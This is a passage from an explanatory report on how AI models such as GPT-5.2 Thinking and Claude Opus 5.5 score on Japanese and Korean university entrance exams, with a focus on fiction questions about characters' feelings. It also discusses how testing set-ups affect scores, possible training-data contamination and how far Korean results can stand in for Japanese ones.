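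Training with rewards raised the mathematics score by 26 percentage points and the average for tasks that need little reasoning by 7.5. These gains suggest that a model trained largely in this way could reach full marks in mathematics while its reading improved more slowly. In Sui and colleagues' test, o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 66.8 percent, slightly below GPT-4o's 67.5. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than DeepSeek-V3 in Foster and colleagues' test, by 49.1 percent to 40.5, but that test includes many questions about logic.

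Foster and colleagues think that later training adds linguistic skills piecemeal rather than producing a general ability to interpret language. The two untrained base models in their study scored under 3 percent, compared with 34.9 and 40.5 percent for the trained versions. Some of that difference must come from the base models' inability to answer questions properly, as on CoQA, so it doesn't show how much they understood. The trained models' uneven results are better evidence of piecemeal learning. If a model picks up skills one at a time, it can be excellent at logic and still miss what "wretch" means in one line of a play.

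The January scores only partly fit this explanation. As expected, GPT-5.2 Thinking got full marks in both mathematics papers and lost marks in Japanese. But it was almost as weak in geography, even though geography questions are no harder for a program to check than those in politics and economy, where the model got full marks.

### Does the score show that AI "cannot understand feelings"?

A model that couldn't work out characters' feelings at all would be very unlikely to score 90 percent on this paper. To get that score, GPT-5.2 Thinking must have answered at least four of the seven story items correctly. With four options per item, random guessing would do that well only about 7 percent of the time. If the model's errors were spread over the paper, as seems likelier, it got five or six of the story items right, or perhaps all seven.

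Still, the model may well have done worse on the story than the average candidate. Candidates lost an average of about 13.5 of its 45 marks, and the model would have lost 14 if it missed two 7-mark items. In that case, its lead over candidates in classical Japanese and kanbun would hide a small deficit in the kind of reading most people find easiest. This claim is much narrower than the popular one, and the published scores neither confirm it nor rule it out.

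Research on models' internal workings also counts against the claim that they only repeat emotional words. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) found that several families of models represent emotions in specific regions of the network. The study drew on appraisal theory, the view in psychology that emotions come from how a person evaluates a situation, such as whether someone else is to blame for it. When the researchers altered a model's internal representation of such an evaluation, the emotion in its output changed in the direction the theory predicts. This suggests that models link situations to emotions in a somewhat human way, though not that they feel anything. Making that link is the main thing a fiction question requires.

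Any errors about feelings are therefore most likely occasional misjudgements of subtly worded options. Models in other studies have made this type of mistake, and one or two would be enough to produce the kind of result that the television programme described. A doubtful answer key could also easily account for one of the errors. It isn't possible to tell a misjudged feeling from a defensible answer without seeing which options the model chose.

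## Does the weakness appear in written answers, in other languages and in newer models?

GPT-5.2 Thinking also did relatively badly in Japanese when it had to write its answers. LifePrompt's scores for the science track of the University of Tokyo's own entrance exam imply that the model earned roughly 61 to 76 percent of the marks in Japanese and at least 90 percent in every other subject. Newer models, however, get full or nearly full marks in Korean on South Korea's national entrance exam, which also has questions about characters' feelings. Those scores suggest that newer models may handle modern fiction well in Japanese too, but the Korean exam has no kanbun or vertical text.

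### Written Japanese at the University of Tokyo and Kyoto University

Applicants to these two universities take the Common Test before the university's own exam. LifePrompt gave three models both universities' 2026 exams. GPT-5.2 Thinking's totals, which Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities’ entrance exams* reported, were higher than those of the best successful applicants:

| Exam | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Best successful applicant |
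|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, humanities | 452 of 550 | 434 |
| Tokyo, sciences | 503 of 550 | 453 |
| Kyoto, law | 771 | 734 |
| Kyoto, medicine | 1,176 | 1,098 |

The Tokyo totals include the Common Test, and Kyodo did not give a separate Japanese score for either university. According to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores*, Nikkei reported that the model struggled with Japanese and history at the University of Tokyo, but that summary doesn't give a Japanese score either.

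황 gives the science total as 503.59. The University of Tokyo scales the Common Test to 110 marks, and the model's overall score rate in January, 96.9 percent, would earn 106.59 of them. That would leave exactly 397 of the 440 marks in the university's own exam, a whole number, which suggests that LifePrompt did the calculation this way.

The model got full marks in mathematics and 90 percent in English. It scored above 90 percent in physics and chemistry, but neither was among its five perfect scores. The rest of the 397 marks must have come from Japanese:

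| Part of the science total | Marks available | Model's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Common Test, scaled | 110 | 106.59 |
| Mathematics | 120 | 120 |
| English | 120 | about 108 |
| Physics and chemistry | 120 | 108 to 120 |
| Japanese | 80 | about 49 to 61 |

If Kyodo rounded the English score, these limits move by less than one mark. On this estimate, Japanese was at least 14 percentage points below every other subject in the science track. This gap is much clearer than the one in January, when a single answer could have put geography last.

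The humanities total is less useful because LifePrompt could have counted any two of the three history and geography papers. If it counted world history, where the model earned about 15 of 60 marks, the model must have earned at least 82 of the 120 marks in Japanese, or 69 percent. This is compatible with the science estimate. Kyoto's totals combine too many unknown scores for a similar calculation.

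A score of 61 to 76 percent may still be good for a written exam. The cram-school company Nagase puts the usual minimum for admission to the University of Tokyo at around 60 percent of the combined total (*最新ＡＩが理三合格レベルを突破、９割に迫る*, 2026). Without the candidates' average in Japanese, we cannot tell how many of the model's lost marks were due to strict marking that affected everyone.

The estimate also provides little evidence about the reported trouble with characters' feelings, because the University of Tokyo usually sets essays and classical texts, not modern fiction, in its Japanese exam. A model could lose marks there by misunderstanding an argument, mistranslating a classical sentence or writing a poor answer about a passage it had understood.

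### What the markers criticised

LifePrompt and the Kawaijuku instructors found that the models were weak at selecting information, composing their answers and understanding what a question required. 황 reports these comments about essay questions in subjects such as world history and Japanese history, so they may not describe the answers in the subject of Japanese. They also apply to all three models, not just GPT-5.2 Thinking.

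The scene with the boy and his mother can show how each weakness would lose marks in Japanese. Suppose an examiner asked candidates to explain the boy's feelings in 60 characters, or about 20 to 25 English words. A good answer would be that he is glad to have his mother to himself but dimly senses that she is lonely without her music.

A candidate who spent half the answer on the parents' divorce would have chosen the wrong information. One who wrote "he is glad and she is lonely" would have the right facts but leave out the link between them, that he senses her loneliness. One who explained why she gave up the violin would have answered a different question. Any of these candidates could have understood the scene well enough to choose the right option on the Common Test.

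Written answers therefore add a difficulty beyond reading, but they also remove one because there are no incorrect options for the model to choose. A low written mark and a wrong multiple-choice answer can have quite different causes, even when both are in Japanese.

The world history result is the clearest sign that composition was a separate problem. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored only 25 percent, and the markers judged that it had the knowledge but connected its points weakly. Google's model scored 80 percent on the same subject, according to The Asia Business Daily. Both models were given questions in the same language, so a general difficulty with Japanese can't explain the gap.

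The markers also took off points for answers that were too long. The University of Tokyo often limits an answer by the number of lines on the answer sheet, and a model given only the question lacks the line length that human candidates can see. When Nagase ran its own test of the exam, it counted a line as 30 characters and gave the models a character limit wherever the question had none. If LifePrompt didn't do the same, some of the lost points may be due to missing instructions.

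Nagase had a related complaint about Japanese history, where the models tended just to summarise the historical sources when the questions required them to explain the sources in the terms historians use for the period. Exam questions in Japanese often require a similar kind of explanation. For example, if the underlined phrase is a metaphor, the answer has to explain what it means, not just repeat the surrounding sentences.

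These weaknesses may not last. The instructors who marked answers in both years found this year's written arguments much better than last year's. In science mathematics, OpenAI's model rose from 38 of 120 marks in 2025 to full marks, according to Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026). Poor written explanations had contributed to the 2025 score.

### A second test of the Tokyo exam

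Nagase tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 25 and 26 February, as soon as each day's exam papers were over. It typed in the text of the questions and supplied only figures and tables as images. Its teachers wrote model answers and a marking scheme the same day and gave partial credit.

All three models scored over 80 percent in both tracks. Claude came first and GPT-5.2 last, although LifePrompt had ranked GPT-5.2 first in the sciences. The other two models were newer versions than the ones LifePrompt used, which may alone explain the change in order.

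GPT-5.2's scores also differed between LifePrompt's and Nagase's tests. LifePrompt's science total implies 90.2 percent on the university's own exam. GPT-5.2 must have scored lower with Nagase, because the best model in that test got just under 90 percent. In the humanities, GPT-5.2 did slightly better with Nagase, scoring over 80 percent against about 78.5. The same model's score can evidently vary by a few percentage points when the input, instructions and markers change.

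Nagase's totals don't show how well the models handled Japanese. Japanese accounts for 120 of the 440 marks in the humanities track, so a model with excellent scores in other subjects could do badly in it and still score above 80 percent overall.

### South Korea's exam in Korean

South Korea's national entrance exam, the College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT), is a closer match for the Common Test because its Korean-language paper is multiple-choice. Candidates answer 45 questions in 80 minutes. Thirty-four are on nonfiction and literature, and the other 11 are on an elective, either Speech and Writing or Language and Media. The exam takes place in November and is named after the next academic year, so the "2027" exam was on 19 November 2026.

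On that day, the broadcaster JTBC gave the newly published Korean exam paper to Claude Opus 5.5. The model answered all 56 questions correctly, including both electives, in about two minutes (김, 2026, *수능 국어 문제 AI한테 던져줬더니 단 '2분' 만에 만점 맞았다*). The free version of ChatGPT scored 76 out of 100, and the free version of Gemini also made mistakes.

Question 17 is similar to the questions that GPT-5.2 Thinking reportedly missed in Japanese. It depended on how to interpret a character's words, and Claude justified its answer by pointing out that the character had never accepted a confession as true. This shows close reading, because a hurried reader could easily confuse talking about a confession with admitting that it is true.

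김 does not give Claude's reasoning setting, the version of ChatGPT or the number of runs, so the result should probably be treated as a single informal attempt. But other testers had similar results with the best models. 정 reports in *10분 만에 푼 국영수 '만점'…"지금의 수능, 더는 안돼"* that the broadcaster SBS gave the year's papers to OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, which got full marks in Korean, mathematics and English in under ten minutes. A Google model that SBS called Gemini Neon missed two questions in English and none in Korean.

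*AI로 수능 풀었더니…GPT·제미나이 '만점', 한국 모델은* (이, 2026), published the day after South Korea's university entrance exam, reported results from a university benchmark that covers the whole exam. The newest models from OpenAI and Google both scored 450 out of 450, which requires full marks in Korean. The best South Korean model, LG's K-EXAONE 2.5, scored more than 35 points lower. A South Korean developer presumably has good reason to train on Korean text, so this gap suggests that a model's general ability matters more than whether its developer works in the language, at least for the exam as a whole.

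A model can get a perfect score and still be prone to mistakes. If Claude Opus 5.5 had a 3 percent chance of missing each question, it would still answer all 56 correctly about 18 percent of the time. At the same error rate, it would lose about 6 of the 200 marks on the Japanese paper on average. If its chance of error were 10 percent, close to the share of marks GPT-5.2 Thinking lost in Japanese, it would get a perfect score only about 0.3 percent of the time.

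### Why ChatGPT's scores in Korean vary so much

ChatGPT scored 76 in JTBC's test and 100 in SBS's test on the same exam paper, but JTBC used the free version and SBS used the newest model. Jung found that the free version did much better in English, where it answered all 28 reading questions correctly. As in Japan, only the English paper is meant for learners of the language, so the better English result does not necessarily show a weakness in Korean.

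How the questions reach the model also matters. In *AI안경 쓰고 수능 풀어보니… 수학 15분 만에 풀고 90점 획득*, a Segye Ilbo reporter photographed the Korean-language exam through camera glasses connected to ChatGPT. The long passages were hard to fit in the picture, and some of the text was cut off or blurred. ChatGPT missed seven of the 45 questions and scored 84.

A more systematic comparison comes from the education company Jinhak, which gave ChatGPT 5.1 Auto the Korean paper from November 2025 in three ways. 유 (2025), in *챗GPT의 대반전…수능 ‘9등급’ 망신 딛고 ‘1등급’ 찍은 비결*, reports these scores for candidates who choose Speech and Writing:

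| Input | Instruction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Images of the paper | Give only the answers | 8 |
| A PDF for each question | Give only the answers | 53 |
| PDFs | Compare the options step by step and give evidence | 95 |

Random guessing among five options would earn about 20 points, so a score of 8 can't be a fair measure of the model's Korean. Something must have gone wrong with the images, the answers or both.

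Changing the input to a PDF raised the score from 8 to 53 with the same instruction, and changing the instruction then raised it to 95. Jinhak concluded that the instructions made the difference, but they account for only about half of it.

GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons before it answers even when the tester doesn't ask for a step-by-step solution, so poor instructions should affect it much less than they affected ChatGPT 5.1 Auto. Still, an effect a quarter as large as either of these would be enough to explain the 10 percent it lost in Japanese.

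With the step-by-step instruction, the model got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly without it. Jinhak thought the instruction could make the model overcomplicate its interpretation of the evidence, which would be a risk in a fiction question where the simplest reading is correct.

### Is there a weakness in Korean itself?

In November 2025, researchers at Yonsei University found what looks like an extreme version of the January result in Japan. The free version of GPT-5 scored 96 in mathematics but only 53 in Korean, even with its better elective. SBS's *'AI 수험생' 어느 대학 갈 수 있을까…챗GPT 수능 성적 압도적 높아* gives the common explanation that foreign companies treat Korean as a lower priority when they train their models.

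Other scores make this explanation hard to accept for the paper as a whole. In late 2024, the startup MarkerAI tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on that year's Korean paper. The model scored 97, while GPT-4o, which did not reason before answering, scored 75. OpenAI released o1-preview before the exam, so the model could not have learned the answers in training.

The one question o1-preview missed was also the hardest for human candidates, 81.5 percent of whom got it wrong. According to The Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT Solves Korean CSAT in 35 Minutes and Achieves 'Top Grade'*, candidates had to apply two nonfiction passages about modernization to new examples, and o1-preview chose a tempting wrong answer. MarkerAI attributed the error to misunderstanding the context and the question's hidden intent.

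GPT-5 had also scored much higher in an earlier test. The Asia Business Daily's *Korean and English Grade 1, Mathematics Grade 2... GPT-5's 2025 CSAT Results* reports that in August 2025 it scored 95 on the Korean exam from November 2024. That exam had been public for months, so GPT-5 may have seen the answers. But Jinhak's 95 came from a new exam, the same one on which the free version of GPT-5 had scored 53.

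A model whose Korean is good enough to score 95 or more can therefore still score around 50 if it reasons too little or can't read the page properly. This doesn't prove that the same happened in Japan, but a low score on a first-language exam is poor evidence of a weakness in that language until someone has tested the model with different set-ups.

Language and Media may be an exception, because it tests knowledge of Korean grammar. The free version of GPT-5 scored 0 out of 24 on this elective. Even with Jinhak's best instructions, ChatGPT 5.1 Auto scored only 14, compared with 21 out of 24 in Speech and Writing. Knowledge of Korean grammar is a little like the knowledge of endings needed for the classical Japanese part, since general reasoning can't easily replace it. By November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had answered all 11 of the elective's questions correctly.

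### Getting literature questions right without the literature

Even a perfect score in Korean may not show that a model read the passages closely. On 17 November 2026, the newspaper Herald Business gave an AI model four literature questions from the previous year's Korean paper without the accompanying literary works. The model answered all four correctly from the options (장, 2026, *지문없이 문제만 보여줬는데도…AI, 수능 문제 다 맞혀냈다*). With five options per question, random guessing would get all four right about once in 625 attempts.

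The model's training data may have included the answers, because the paper had been public for a year. It may also have included the works. A model can also infer much of a story from the options. In CSAT questions, the correct choice is often the one statement that is not appropriate, so the other four describe the work correctly. A model can use those four to reconstruct the outline of the story and then look for the option that doesn't fit.

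Reconstructing the story from the answer options should be harder on the Japanese paper, where candidates usually have to choose the most appropriate option. Four of the options are then wrong in some way, so a model that relied on them would get a misleading picture. High scores in Korean may therefore overstate how well the same models would do in Japanese, even if both papers were equally hard for people.

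Testers could measure how much a model relies on the answer options fairly easily by giving it a new exam paper with and without the passages. A model that scored nearly as well without them would not have needed to read them closely. Four questions from an old exam paper are too few to show how much of a normal score comes from the options.

### GPT-5.2 and the models that followed it

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, about three months after GPT-5.2. An OpenAI engineer compared the two on South Korea's November 2025 CSAT. GPT-5.2 scored 408.4 points with humanities electives and 406.3 with science electives, while GPT-5.4 scored 419.6 and 415.9. GPT-5.4 had nearly full marks in Korean, according to ZDNet Korea's *"전국 1등 안부럽네"…수능 테스트서 만점 받은 GPT-5.4, 오픈AI 지사장도 '만족'*.

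The head of OpenAI's South Korean office took this as evidence that GPT-5.4 was much better at following the logic of long texts. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that interpretation. ZDNet Korea also gives no separate Korean score for GPT-5.2, so that model may already have been nearly as good at Korean, with most of the gain coming from other subjects.

Later models improved slightly on GPT-5.4's results. The Yonsei team's GPT-5.5 test produced 446.5 out of 450, with about three wrong answers, as reported in 오마이뉴스's *3년 전 수능, AI로 의대 합격?* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra became the first model to get full marks on a wider version of the same exam, with four electives and no internet access. The Korea Times' *GPT-6 Astra aces Korean college entrance exam* (2026) gives the other leading scores, which set a lower limit on each model's result in Korean:

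| Model | Total out of 450 | Lowest possible score in Korean, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 450 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 | 448.5 | 98.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 448 | 98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 447.5 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 445 | 95 |

The last column assumes that every mark a model lost was in Korean. This is certainly too harsh on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which missed questions in physics and a social studies subject. None of these models had a serious weakness in the Korean paper, though they may have seen the questions and answers in training. The perfect scores of November 2026 are better evidence because they came within a day or so of a new exam.

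### How far can these results stand in for Japanese?

Korean and Japanese share some features that matter for reading fiction. Writers of both languages often leave out the subject, and both languages use honorifics that show how people stand in relation to each other. A model that can follow an unnamed speaker through a Korean story has a skill it also needs for a Japanese one.

The Korean and Japanese exam papers differ more than the languages do. The Korean paper is printed horizontally, so it doesn't test whether a newer model can read vertical text reliably. It also has nothing like kanbun. A model could get full marks in Korean without being able to read kanbun or classical Japanese, which together carry nearly half the marks on the Japanese paper.

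China's entrance exam, the gaokao, would be a harder test of composition. Sung Ki-sun, a former head of the institute that sets the CSAT, told 정 that about three quarters of the gaokao answer sheet is for written answers. The essay alone is worth 60 of the 150 marks in the Chinese-language paper. A model that answered every reading question correctly but earned only 40 for its essay would score 87 percent, so readers could learn little about its reading ability from the total unless the testers published the two marks separately and named the markers.

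None of the testers in South Korea gave the newest models the Japanese paper. Nagase's February test included two models newer than the ones LifePrompt used, but its published ranking covers the whole University of Tokyo exam. The scores in Korean make it likely that GPT-6 Astra and the latest Claude models would score above 90 percent on modern Japanese fiction, but they are much weaker evidence about classical Japanese and kanbun.

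Testing those models on the January 2026 paper now would not be very informative, because its answers have been online for more than ten months. The next Common Test, in January 2027, will have questions that cannot be in any current model's training data.
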